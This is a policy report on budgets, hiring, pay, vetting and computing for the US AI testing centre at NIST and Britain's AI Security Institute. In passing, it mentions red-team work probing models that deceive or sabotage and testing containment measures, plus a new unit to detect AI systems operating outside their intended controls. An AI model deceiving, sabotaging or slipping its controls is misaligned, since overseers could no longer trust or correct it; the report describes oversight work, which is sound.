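For 2026, Congress directed NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement, and "up to" $10 million on expanding that work through the centre, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. Because the $10 million is a maximum, NIST's managers could give the centre less without defying Congress.

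IFP puts the centre's budget at $15 million because it also counts half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which the centre received across fiscal 2025 and 2026. The loan was for testing models and helping federal agencies adopt AI securely, a narrower purpose than the centre's mandate. Those two years are now over, so unless something replaces the loan, the centre has a third less to spend than IFP's figure.

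For fiscal 2027, the administration requested a total of $27 million, close to the cost of IFP's limited centre. According to IFP, officials prepared the request before the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and the government was largely unprepared for those models' ability to carry out cyberattacks.

According to the House Science Committee's briefing, about $11 million of the increase would fund testing of American and foreign systems for their capabilities, vulnerabilities and threats to national security. The other $5 million would fund researching and publishing evaluations of frontier models, and promoting AI that "protects free speech and American values".

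The same request would cut NIST's total funding by more than half, from $1,847 million to $854 million. Much of the cut comes from the end of one-off projects that Congress had chosen. But funding for quantum technology would also fall by $28 million and for biotechnology by $19 million, while AI would gain $17 million. The centre relies on NIST's other laboratories, and some of them would lose money to pay for its growth.

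Congress has not yet settled the 2027 figure. The House committee passed its bill in May by 32 votes to 28 (House Appropriations Committee, *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026). According to House Appropriations Committee Democrats, the bill provides $725 million, excluding local projects, for the NIST research account that pays for the centre. That is $119 million below the 2026 level. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own version on 12 November, six weeks into the financial year.

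The Commerce Department is running on a stopgap law, and such laws normally hold agencies close to the previous year's spending. Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* gives the law's expiry date as 11 December.

Tom Cole, who chairs the House Appropriations Committee, has drafted a bill to extend funding to 19 March 2027 (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520*, 2026). The draft contains full-year budgets for Congress and for veterans and military construction, but none for the Commerce Department. If it passes, the centre's managers could be nearly halfway through the fiscal year before they know whether they can fill the new posts.

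### What Britain provides

The AI Security Institute reports funding of £66 million per financial year. That is about $89 million at the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* (October 2026), slightly more than the cost IFP gives for an equipped American centre. The institute has more than 100 technical staff. It also has priority access to public supercomputers on which Britain is spending over £1.5 billion, so its budget may not include all of its computing costs.

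Civil Service World's *Spending Review* gives another figure, £240 million, as AISI's share of a £2 billion AI package that the Treasury announced in June 2025. Highways Magazine reports that the package runs from 2026-27 to 2029-30. That averages £60 million a year over the four years, slightly less than AISI's own figure. The gap might come from uneven spending between years or from money outside the package.

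On 24 October 2026 HM Treasury promised "an additional £120 million investment" in AISI for testing, research and technical standards (*Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The chancellor, John Healey, included it in his Budget four days later.

The Treasury didn't say how many years the £120 million covers, although it described another item in the same package, on AI and jobs, as £10 million per year. If AISI spent the full £120 million in one year on top of the £66 million, it would have £186 million that year. Over three years it would have £106 million a year, and over four years £96 million. AISI's budget is clearly going up, but it could grow by less than half or nearly triple. An official who cites the £120 million should first ask the Treasury how much of it falls in each year.

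Koopman (2026), in *Budget 2026*, lists the sum simply as £120 million for AISI, which a reader could easily mistake for the institute's whole budget. Koopman also describes a new £40 million unit to detect and respond to AI systems operating outside their intended controls. In its announcement, the Treasury doesn't explain how the unit will divide the work with AISI, whose research already covers loss of control. Adding the unit's money to AISI's would give a misleading total.

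| Published sum | What it is | Rough value a year |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Ceiling in the US appropriation for fiscal 2026 | $10 million |
| $10 million | Loan to the US centre, spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026 | $5 million |
| $27 million | US request for fiscal 2027, not yet law | $27 million |
| £66 million | AISI's funding per financial year | $89 million |
| £240 million | AISI's part of a package running to 2029-30 | $80 million if spread over four years |
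| £120 million | Addition for AISI, no years given | $40 million over four years, $161 million in one |

Most of the confusion over totals comes from mixing these kinds of money. ABC News put the US centre's budget at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. That ratio fits £240 million spread over four years, but using AISI's own £66 million makes it about one-ninth. Others quote the $55 million for all of NIST's AI work, or the $20 million and $100 million a year in the pending bills, which are only authorisations. The 2027 request is also easy to misread, because IFP describes $11 million as the centre's existing base, while the House briefing lists $11 million as part of the increase.

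### Comparisons with other agencies

The Commerce Department also contains the Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports of sensitive technology such as advanced chips. The Senate's bill would give the bureau $414.2 million, according to Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, more than 40 times the testing centre's $10 million. The bureau needs a larger budget because it enforces the law, which involves issuing licences and investigating suspects. But the centre's work includes studying how far Chinese models lag, which helps to show whether the export controls are working. Spending another few million dollars on that work looks reasonable beside the cost of enforcing the controls.

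At the other extreme, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy has about $8 million a year and 33 posts, or roughly $240,000 a post. It advises the president and runs no laboratory. IFP's centre would cost almost twice as much per person. A minister who wants only advice can pay something close to the lower amount, but the advisers will depend on tests run by others.

IFP calculates that the centre would get $850 million a year if the United States spent the same share of its government budget on AI evaluation as Britain does. This is a weak argument for a bigger budget. Testing a given model takes about the same work in any country, so the cost doesn't grow with the size of the state. For the same reason, a small country with a tenth of AISI's budget can't expect a tenth of its results, since a team below a certain size can't test a model properly at all.

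### Where the money can come from

The best source of money for salaries is an appropriation, which is money that a legislature has voted for a named purpose. In the United States, Congress passes appropriations annually and often late, but it can protect them from a president who wants to cut them. For 2026, the Trump administration proposed cutting the science agencies by 24% to 57%, according to Federal Budget IQ, and Congress rejected most of the cuts.

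For 2027 the administration proposed ending a NIST programme that supports small manufacturers through a national network of centres. The House bill keeps the programme's $175 million. The AI centre has no such presence in members' districts, but it does have outside supporters. In April, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) sent House appropriators a letter asking for more money for NIST and the AI centre. The letter's 26 signatories included universities, software companies and IFP.

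How long an agency has to spend its money matters as well as the amount. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026) would give the International Trade Administration $590 million, with $102 million of it available until September 2028. A testing body that hires slowly needs a clause like that. Without one, money for posts still empty when the fiscal year ends in September is usually lost, or managers hurry to spend it on contracts. Britain's multi-year settlements serve partly the same purpose, and AISI reports "long-term resourcing commitments", which should make it easier to offer a researcher a job for more than a year.

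If the legislature won't approve new money, the parent agency can reallocate its own. IFP suggests drawing on NIST's main research account, which it puts at about $1.1 billion, roughly 70% of it flexible. Reallocation is quick and needs no new law, but Congress has limited it. Under the 2026 spending deal, agencies need the committees' prior approval to move money out of any listed programme, and the centre's own line has a $10 million ceiling. The House bill would also cut the account to $725 million, and raising the centre's budget from $10 million to $84 million would take about a tenth of that. Colleagues whose budgets are cut to fund a new centre will want the money back under the next director.

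One-off funds are best spent on one-off costs. IFP points to the Commerce Department's Nonrecurring Expenses Fund, which is typically worth tens of millions of dollars a year. Such money is better spent on a secure room or a set of servers, which will outlast the fund, than on salaries. A body that hires twenty people on a two-year loan has to find their pay again in the third year, and the best of them will probably have left before then.

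Under an American law called the Economy Act, other agencies could pay the centre to test, for example, whether a model is safe for their staff. Payment shows that an agency wants the results, but it also lets the agency choose what is studied, and agencies are unlikely to pay for research into dangers that have not yet appeared. They can instead lend staff at no charge, but they can recall them in a crisis, when the testers need them most. IFP regards all of these as stopgaps that couldn't support even its limited centre.

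A linked foundation is a charity that raises private money for a public body. The EPIC Act, a bill that IFP supports, would create one for NIST so that companies and philanthropists could pay for fellowships and joint projects. A foundation can move faster than a department and pay for things that appropriations rules make difficult. But donors can stop giving at any time, and they tend to prefer new projects to routine work. IFP still wants appropriations to fund the core work, and in May it was unsure whether the bill would pass.

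Companies can also contribute in kind. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab will get £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab will be an independent non-profit, and the companies will provide their share as computing, model credits and technical support, according to Ingham (2026), in *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget*. A budget should list in-kind contributions separately from cash, because a lab can't pay staff with model credits and the supplier sets the price at which the credits are counted. Such contributions would also create a conflict of interest for a body that tests the donors' own models.

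A levy on AI companies looks more durable, because they would be legally required to pay it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its costs from the companies it regulates. But a levy needs a law, and a US agency also needs permission to keep the proceeds, since agencies must normally hand their receipts to the Treasury. For example, the Senate bill expressly allows the International Trade Administration to keep the $12 million in fees included in its $590 million.

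A levy for testing frontier models would also have very few payers. If five developers split $84 million a year equally, each would owe about $17 million, and if one left, the budget would fall short by that amount. A government that chooses a levy should promise to make up any shortfall for at least a year.

A sensible mix would fund salaries and routine tests from a multi-year appropriation, equipment from one-off funds, and extra tests from payments by the departments that ask for them. If the core team depends on loans, gifts and borrowed staff, the body is in trouble even if its total funding looks adequate.

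### The case against a larger budget

Some of those asking for more money have a stake in the outcome. IFP was campaigning for a bigger budget when it produced its estimate, and it consulted evaluation organisations, some of which could win contracts from a better-funded centre. ABC News reports that OpenAI has also urged policymakers to give the centre more money. The centre's duties are also negotiable because, as IFP notes, the AI Action Plan recommends them without legal force.

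IFP costed the duties separately, so a sceptic of any one duty can see what removing it would save. For example, a legislature that wanted little besides testing could drop much of the fourth workstream, which includes coordinating with industry and pressing for American standards abroad. That workstream accounts for about $16 million of the $84 million, including its share of support and computing.

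A harder question is whether the centre could spend the money well. It had about a dozen staff in 2024, and IFP's equipped version would have 184. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the House Science Committee in July that experts in testing could easily earn more in the private sector. Unlike the sceptics, he concluded that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources", because recruiting good people for tours of duty costs money. The difficulty of hiring and the need for money to do it together support a budget that grows as the posts fill, rising from $10 million but not reaching $84 million next year.

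Obernolte withdrew his $100 million amendment because he wanted to be certain of the right figure first. The drawback of waiting is that a centre with $10 million won't generate much evidence about how a centre with $50 million would perform.

The centre's recent record is the best argument against increasing its funding now. It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, and more money won't fix either problem. Without published research, Congress can't easily judge what it is paying for. But the 2027 request includes money for publishing evaluations, and Congress could make part of the increase conditional on the centre publishing them, with an exception for findings that would help an attacker.

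On these figures, $27 million is a reasonable next step for the American centre, as long as computing has its own protected budget line from the start. If half of the new posts are still empty after a year, the centre needs better hiring rules before more money. If the posts are full and the testers are turning models away or waiting for computing time, the budget is too small.

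## Hiring and keeping technical staff

AISI had about 30 technical staff in spring 2024. Two years later it had more than 100, according to the annual report of its parent department, DSIT (2026). It grew despite paying far less than the companies whose models it tests, though it also lost several of its best-known people over the same period.

### Which skills, and in what order

Machine learning researchers design the tests and try to get the best performance out of each model. They have to experiment to do this, because a model's score depends heavily on the tools and instructions it is given. They then have to check what the score means. IFP points out that evaluators must comb through hundreds of pages of a model's written reasoning to see whether it solved a problem by brute force, or failed because the question was faulty.

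Software engineers build and maintain the systems that run the tests. Cyber security specialists build simulated networks and judge whether an attack would work on a real one. Biologists and chemists choose harmless tasks to stand in for dangerous ones, and judge whether a model's instructions would work in a laboratory. Policy staff find out what officials have to decide and when. Operations staff recruit, buy computing power, arrange vetting and keep the premises secure.

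A new institute should hire its director and chief scientist first, because strong researchers choose a job partly for the people they will work with. Within three months of its founding, AISI announced that it had recruited Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and an Oxford professor, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute recruits Google DeepMind researcher* (2024). A good recruiter should start in the same month as the director and chief scientist, or the researchers will spend their first six months screening job applications.

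Engineers come next, because a biologist who arrives before there is a working test system will write questions that nobody can run. A new body can avoid some of the engineering work by using Inspect, AISI's free software for running evaluations. Several other national institutes already use it, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri note in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026).

A first team of thirty might look like this:

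| Role | Posts | When to hire |
|---|---|---|
| Director | 1 | Months 1–3 |
| Chief scientist and head of engineering | 2 | Months 1–3 |
| Operations (recruitment, security, purchasing, finance) | 4 | Recruiter at once, the rest by month 6 |
| Policy | 2 | One at once, one by month 12 |
| Software engineers | 7 | Months 3–9 |
| Machine learning researchers | 7 | Months 3–12 |
| Cyber security specialists | 4 | Months 6–12 |
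| Biologists and chemists | 3 | Months 6–12 |

That is 23 technical staff and seven support staff, a higher share of support than the one in six to ten that IFP recommends. A small body can't avoid this, because it needs people to handle security and purchasing whether it has twenty testers or a hundred. A country that worries mostly about cyberattacks could move the biology posts to cyber security and borrow biologists from a defence laboratory when it needs them. IFP similarly expects the American centre to develop its weapons tests with other agencies.

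A body of thirty people would be wrong to copy AISI's present structure. AISI has separate teams for cyber and autonomous systems, chemistry and biology, human influence, alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend) and red-teaming. The red team alone has three sub-teams, one of which looks for models that deceive or sabotage. Another attacks the safeguards against misuse, and the third tests the measures companies use to contain a model that misbehaves. In the smaller body, such specialised teams would have two or three members each, and their work would stop whenever one of them left.

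### How Britain pays above the usual rates

Ordinary civil service salaries would put off most of these people, so AISI adds a technical allowance to the base salary. Most of its technical offers total between £65,000 and £145,000, according to the AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest*, a standing advertisement for its red team. The institute also pays 28.97% of the base salary into the employee's pension, but nothing on the allowance. The last column below shows this pension contribution for each base salary.

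| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total pay | Employer's pension payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 | £11,545 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 | £13,719 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 | £17,851 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 | £21,613 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 | £21,613 |

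An engineer who joins at Level 5 on £110,000, the middle of the band, has a base of £61,620 and an allowance of £48,380. The institute pays pension contributions on her base alone, which come to £17,851 and bring her pay and pension to £127,851. If the pension covered her whole salary, the institute would contribute £31,867, or £14,016 more. When she compares the offer with a company's, the pension is therefore worth about 16% of her pay rather than 29%. Promotion from Level 6 to Level 7 would not increase the pension contribution, because both levels have the same base.

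The AI Security Institute advertised a non-technical post, Strategy Lead, at £54,415. The engineer's base salary is only about £7,000 higher, but the allowance brings her total pay to twice the Strategy Lead's.

A Level 7 researcher at the top of the pay scale earns more than some of the officials who run the department. AISI's former director, Oliver Ilott, became an interim director general in August 2025 at a full-year salary of £135,000 to £140,000, according to DSIT's accounts. The institute advertised the post of AISI director in June 2026 at £100,000 to £162,500 (AI Security Institute's *Director AISI*). A government will not be able to hire these researchers if its finance ministry insists that nobody earn more than their boss.

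### American pay and company pay

The general pay scale for American federal employees in Washington went up to about $195,000 in 2025, the salary IFP used in its costing. AISI pays technical staff below its senior leaders up to £145,000, which *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The New York Times, May 2026) converted to about $195,000. The American centre can therefore match AISI's pay for these staff under ordinary rules.

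The pay scale is unlikely to be the main reason AISI grew so much larger than the American centre. The American centre has had about a ninth of AISI's funding, and the people it wants to hire often have better-paid alternatives at home than researchers in London do.

American agencies can also pay above the ceiling by creating senior-level and scientific posts, which have their own pay scale, or by hiring into the excepted service, which covers federal jobs outside the normal competitive rules. IFP thinks the centre will need these routes for senior researchers and team leads. NIST's separate power to appoint critical technical experts is limited to 15 people. Direct hiring authority, which lets an agency skip much of the usual ranking of applicants when there is a severe shortage, speeds up hiring but does not raise pay.

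Government pay is far below what the companies offer. The New York Times reports that many of AISI's staff gave up multimillion-dollar packages. Even $2 million would be about ten times the top of either government's ordinary range, so raising that range by a fifth would not attract anyone who is choosing based on pay. A government salary has to be high enough to live comfortably in the capital and perhaps support a family, but beyond that, governments have to attract people with other aspects of the job.

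A few higher salaries would still be worth paying. If AISI paid three senior researchers £300,000 each instead of £145,000, it would cost an extra £465,000 a year, or 0.7% of its £66 million budget. The objection is political, because newspapers would certainly report the salaries.

### Hiring quickly

Hiring quickly costs less than paying higher salaries and may matter nearly as much. Leading AI researchers expect to start work about a week after applying, according to *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), by Britain's Civil Service Commission. The law normally requires the civil service to hire on merit through fair and open competition, which takes far longer. The Commission regulates this process and can make exceptions.

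AISI approached it in 2024, and together they devised a system of "class approvals":

1. The department shows that the work is urgent and that nobody elsewhere in government has the skills.
2. The Commission approves a small number of appointments of a given type, instead of examining each person's case.
3. AISI puts every candidate through several technical and behavioural interviews.
4. AISI reports on how it has used the approvals, and the Commission checks that it kept to the conditions.
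5. If the record is good, the Commission raises the number.

The Commission also publishes the exceptions it approves for senior posts. It has since extended the method to other organisations, which suggests it found the risk acceptable. A government with a similar merit rule could copy the arrangement without changing the law.

These appointments, however, are temporary. Gisela Stuart, the Commission's head, wrote to heads of department that exceptions would initially be approved for up to two years (Stuart (2024)). If a body hires its whole first team this way, their terms could all end within a few months of each other. Managers should start moving the people they want to keep into permanent posts about a year before their terms end.

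AISI doesn't use the fast route for every job. In August 2026 it was recruiting someone to plan and run research projects in its cyber team. The hiring process had six stages, including a take-home exercise and four interviews (AI Security Institute's *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*). That is thorough, but a candidate who already has an offer from a company may not wait for it to finish.

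### Borrowing people

On a secondment, someone works for the government temporarily and then returns to their employer. The Civil Service Commission's *October 2025 Exceptions at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists senior secondments across government lasting from six to 17 months. The two at AISI's parent department, neither in an AI testing job, were for six and eight months. Six months is long enough to build one test or write one report, but too short for a team leader, who would leave just as the team had learned to work together. Secondees from AI companies also have a conflict of interest if they test their employer's models.

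Universities are a better source of borrowed staff. Under the US Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a federal agency can borrow people from universities, state and local governments and some non-profits for up to two years, extendable by two more. They can return to their old jobs afterwards, which makes the move less risky for a professor. The act doesn't cover staff of ordinary companies, so the centre can't use it to borrow an engineer from OpenAI.

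Fellowships suit people at the start of their careers, but they only help a government hire if they lead to a government job. Otherwise the government trains people for AI companies. IFP recommends hackathons and targeted programmes to bring new people and ideas into government, though it doubts that a centre with $26 million a year could run the hackathons.

### Nationality and vetting

The UK's AI Security Institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and will sponsor their visas, according to its *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*. Xander Davies, the American who leads its red team, chose London over a technology job in San Francisco, The New York Times reports. Non-technical staff, who are easier to find, must meet the usual civil service rules, for instance through Commonwealth citizenship or settled status. American federal agencies are much more restricted,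 since they can normally give competitive posts only to citizens, and many machine learning researchers in the United States were born elsewhere.

Security vetting narrows the field again. Every AISI recruit needs a criminal record check and basic identity checks. Beyond that, the careers page gives these rough requirements:

| Clearance | Recent UK residence usually needed |
|---|---|
| Counter Terrorism Check | 2 years or more |
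| Security Check | 2 years or more |
| Developed Vetting, the highest of the three | 10 years or more |

The institute's advertisements don't always match the table. For example, the advertisement for a programme manager in the cyber team, a post that needed Security Check clearance, asked for five years' residence. Applicants from abroad should ask about the residence requirement for their particular post before resigning from their current job.

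Under the ten-year rule, a researcher who moves to Britain to join AISI will usually not qualify for access to the most secret material before the middle of the next decade. Some of the people who understand the models best will never see the intelligence on who is trying to misuse them. The practical solution is for a small group of staff with high clearance, mostly long-term residents, to turn secret concerns into questions that their colleagues can test with harmless substitutes.

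Higher levels of security vetting can take months, even for applicants who qualify. A body should design most of its jobs so that people can start unclassified work after basic checks. If every post needs high clearance from the first day, good applicants will accept other offers while they wait.

### Who came and who left

AISI has recruited from British intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, including OpenAI and Google, which is an impressive record for a three-year-old body. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call the technical staff AISI's "most critical asset".

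The institute began losing staff early. Nitarshan Rajkumar, who helped create it, left the civil service in August 2024 after two years (UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024)). In March 2025 the AI Security Institute's *AISI Team* page listed five leaders. By October 2026 at least four of them had left those posts. Ilott had moved to the department, Jade Leung had become vice-chair, and the careers page described Irving and Yarin Gal, a research director, as former staff.

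The AI Security Institute's director also changed during 2026. Adam Beaumont, previously a top AI official at the intelligence agency GCHQ, was interim director in May. Henry de Zoete was director in October, when he gave evidence to MPs (UK Parliament's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026)). At the end of November, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) listed de Zoete and Burnikell as directors.

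Irving's departure was the most serious loss. He had led research teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before joining AISI in April 2024, and later became chief scientist. In *Reflections on AISI*, he said he was moving back to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons, called AISI his favourite job so far, and promised to stay on as an adviser. He then co-founded Resolution, an alignment non-profit. Researchers from AISI's alignment team, which had run a £30 million grant programme, joined him.

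Governments compete for technical staff with charities like Resolution as well as with companies. Resolution plans to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving has promised it $108 million, and $52 million more depending on its hiring and its need for computing (Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*). The first sum alone exceeds AISI's funding for a year, though Resolution will presumably spread it over several. With that much money, it can offer public-spirited research without civil service pay rules, which must sound attractive to many of AISI's staff.

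Other staff leave for organisations that pay modestly. Tom Reed, who worked mostly on pre-deployment testing at AISI, moved to the think tank GovAI and then to 80,000 Hours, where he interviews people about AI. The field keeps these people's expertise, and they still know what governments need and may come back, but AISI has to find others to do their work.

### Turnover

It is hard to tell from published turnover figures how many technical staff leave AISI. In 2025–26, 12.8% of staff left its parent department, including 6.3% who left the civil service altogether. The rest moved to other departments, which is common for policy officials but rare for machine learning researchers. The core department had over 3,600 staff at the end of the year, so if 33 of AISI's technical staff, about a third of them, had left in a single year, they would have accounted for less than one percentage point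 of the department's turnover.

Headcounts don't show how many people left. AISI could have lost ten technical staff or sixty and still had a net gain of 70. The EU AI Office's published total doesn't show departures either. A funder should ask each body how many technical staff left in the past year, how long they had stayed on average, and where they went.

Some arithmetic shows why the length of service matters so much. When a body is neither growing nor shrinking:

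hires needed each year = number of staff ÷ average stay in years

A body with 100 technical staff must hire 25 people a year if they stay four years on average, and 50 if they stay two. If a newcomer takes six months to become fully useful, about 25 of the 100 are still learning at any time when people stay two years, compared with about 12 when they stay four. Persuading people to stay a third and fourth year would therefore help the body's testing as much as a lot of extra money for salaries.

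Job security is one of the few things governments can offer technical staff that companies often can't. The Trump administration weakened this advantage in early 2025 by dismissing probationary employees across federal agencies, including some at NIST. Probationary employees are mostly people in their first year or two in a post. Dismissing them is especially dangerous for a new testing body, because nearly everyone in it is a recent hire. Managers lose people they have just spent months recruiting, and the next candidates will have read about the dismissals. A government that wants to cut staff while building technical capacity should exempt the technical posts by name before the cuts begin.

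### Can governments compete?

Governments can't compete on salary for AI talent, but AISI has hired more than 100 technical people, some of whom had much better offers. One reason Irving gave in *Why I joined AISI* was that coordination on AI is important and short of resources. Other attractions are early access to unreleased models, the freedom to publish some of the work, and the chance to brief people who run the country. In a later essay, Irving wrote that he had been wrong to think most worthwhile safety research had to happen inside a company, though some of it is still easier there.

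He also found that AISI met less friction from the rest of government as it produced results. If that is typical, hiring should become easier after the first good piece of work, and a new body would benefit from publishing one early.

This evidence comes largely from people who took the jobs and from an institute with a reason to sound attractive. It leaves out researchers who saw pay of £145,000 and decided not to apply. The New York Times describes recruiting as a challenge even for AISI, whose staff speak of a government "tour of duty". Senior posts seem the hardest to keep filled. In June 2026 the institute was looking for a co-leader with a substantial body of frontier research (AI Security Institute's *Chief Research Officer*), and in October it was inviting research directors to express an interest.

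A government can probably hire very good people, many of them young, for a few years each, but it will struggle to keep experienced research leaders for longer. A body that plans for this turnover will write down its methods, train deputies and treat former staff as potential recruits. It should also tell applicants about any restrictions on their next job, which can last up to a year after leaving for officials below senior rank.

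Other governments may find it hard to repeat AISI's experience. London already had DeepMind and several universities with strong AI departments, and AISI was the first body of its kind. A country without a large local pool of researchers would have to attract people from abroad, so its rules on employing foreign nationals would matter more than its pay scale.

### Signs of trouble

Vacancies are the easiest thing to check, and the best measure is how many funded posts are empty and for how long. Advertisements are less reliable. The AI Security Institute listed eight openings in October 2026, but at least four were invitations to express interest rather than specific jobs. When a technical post stays empty for six months, it is usually because the pay is wrong, the process is too slow or the job is unattractive, and rejected offers will show which.

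Dependence on a few people is harder to see from outside, but a manager can check for it by asking who would run each important test if its author resigned. Colleagues also tend to leave together, as some of AISI's alignment researchers did, so a programme can lose its leader and the obvious successors in the same month. Extra duties make this dependence worse. Cavanaugh and Camilleri advise AISI not to become a research funder or lead the use of AI in public services, because this could overstretch its technical staff.

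Contractors can help with a sudden rush of work, but they become a risk when only they know how the systems run. AISI's parent department had 253 highly paid contractors in its core department at the end of March 2026, and 183 of them had been there for less than a year. Spending on temporary staff in the department and its agencies rose from £36 million to £92 million in a year. Those figures cover the department's many digital projects as well as AISI, so they don't show that AISI has this problem. A director can check for it by asking permanent staff to repeat last quarter's most important test without the contractors' help. If they can't, the body depends on its contractors, who will be in a strong position to negotiate when their contracts come up for renewal.

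## Computing power and secure test facilities

A testing team needs computing power to query company models, to run open-weight models itself, and to train or alter models for research. Budget papers tend to put all three uses on one line, although each has different suppliers and is billed differently. A team with plenty of computing power for one use can be short of it for another.

### Querying, running and training

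A closed model stays on its developer's servers. Testers send it tasks and pay by the token, a fragment of a word, for what it reads and writes:

cost = models × tasks × attempts × tokens per attempt × price per token

Testers choose everything except the price. They need almost no specialised chips, but they need ordinary servers because an AI agent (a model that carries out a task of many steps by itself) must have a computer to work on.

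A team that runs an open-weight model pays for chips by the hour, whether they are busy or idle. The minimum number of chips depends on how much memory the model needs. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte, so it needs at least eight chips with 141 gigabytes each. At an assumed rent of $3 per chip-hour, eight chips cost about $210,000 a year if they run constantly, and $53,000 if the team switches them off three-quarters of the time. The tests themselves can be cheap. When AISI ran open-weight and closed models through simulated cyberattacks, the open-weight ones cost a fraction as much, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

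Studying what makes models dangerous or safe often requires training them. In October 2026, for example, AISI reported that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models was an effective safeguard, but that further training by someone else might undo it. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token of training text. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²² operations. A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 8,300 hours, which would cost about $25,000 at $3 an hour. A study that compares twenty versions of the model would cost about half a million dollars.

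| Use | Commercial cloud | National supercomputer | Credits from developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Querying company models | Sells access to many released models and hosts the agents' computers | Can't run the models, because their owners keep the parameters | Quick and free, but the company under test controls the supply |
| Running open-weight models | Ready within hours; wasteful if chips sit idle | Cheap for the testers, if the operator allows long interactive jobs | Rarely any help |
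| Training or altering models | Starts fast, with a large bill | The best fit, if the queue is short | Only for whatever alterations the developer offers on its own models |

Even a body with little cash should pay for its core tests itself and use computing credits only for extra ones, because credits create a conflict of interest.

AISI's priority access to Britain's public supercomputers helps most with training. One of them, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has more than 5,000 AI chips, and 256 of those could finish the $25,000 training run above in about a day and a half. Public machines also suit work on secure methods of fine-tuning (training a finished model further), which the UK government listed among the tools the institute might develop. The access doesn't reduce what the institute pays to query Claude or GPT.

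A government copying this arrangement should state in writing how many chip-hours a month "priority" gives the testers, how long they may have to wait, and whether they can interrupt a university's job when a new model arrives. A country without such a machine has no reason to build one for testing, since renting chips for many years of small training studies would cost far less.

### Why cheap tests can mislead

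The number of tokens a model is allowed per attempt can change its test results. In March 2026, AISI and the security firm Irregular found that larger allowances raised success rates on cyber tasks, and that newer models gained more than older ones. AISI's follow-up briefing in July, *More compute, more capability*, also covered software engineering, mathematics, academic questions and healthcare.

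AISI tested each model at token limits ranging from low to high and recorded its success rate, reliability and efficiency, and the difficulty of the tasks it completed. Most testers fix one limit and report one score. The extra tokens could go into one long attempt, which gives an agent time to find and correct its mistakes, or into several shorter ones.

| What AISI tested | Limit per task | Effect |
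|---|---|---|
| Narrow cyber tasks | 10 million tokens or more | About 8% of tasks fell only at this level, some at up to 50 million |
| Software engineering | Raised from 1 million to 10 million | Performance rose by about 25% |
| Mathematics and academic questions | Raised from 1 million to 5 million | Performance rose by about 22% |
| Healthcare questions | Up to the usual limit | Every model levelled off before reaching it |
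| Length of cyber task that the leading models complete 80% of the time | Raised from 2.5 million to 50 million | From roughly 2 hours of skilled human work to 14 |

AISI found that, for jobs in cyber security and software, the tokens an agent needs rise roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute job uses thousands of tokens, an hour's work uses millions, and a week's work uses billions. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, including the long network attacks that officials are worried about. No model could finish The Last Ones, a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, until AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens.

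The token limit also affects how fast AI seems to be improving. With 2.5 million tokens per task, AISI had estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. With 50 million tokens, the trend for models released in the past year is about 60% steeper. Applying that increase to the earlier estimate gives a doubling every 2.9 months, though this is only a rough guide because the periods differ. At that rate, task length would grow about 17-fold in a year instead of sixfold.

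AISI advises testers to publish a curve of scores against token budgets instead of a single score, and to treat a score that was still rising when the test stopped as a lower bound. It is also trying to establish "minimum informative budgets", beyond which more tokens no longer help a model solve harder tasks, and to predict the results of large-budget runs from smaller ones.

These findings call for caution because AISI has checked the link with human working time only in cyber security and software, where an agent can test its own work. The healthcare result suggests that more tokens help little where it can't. Newer models also did worse than their predecessors on some 10% to 30% of tasks. A hostile state can already pay for more computing than a cheap test uses. Such a test arguably shows what an ordinary criminal can afford, but only until prices fall. A minister can better judge a reassuring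 score by knowing whether it had stopped rising when the test ended.

The limit on tokens per attempt affects how much testing can cost. AISI's analysis of human working time used 78 of its cyber tasks. If ten models attempted each task ten times, they would make 7,800 attempts. At an assumed $1 per million tokens, these would cost at most $19,500 with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and $390,000 with a limit of 50 million. The actual cost would be lower, because an agent that succeeds early stops using tokens. AISI has also released optstop, free software that ends a series of tests once the estimate is precise enough and continues where it is still uncertain.

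### Zero Energy

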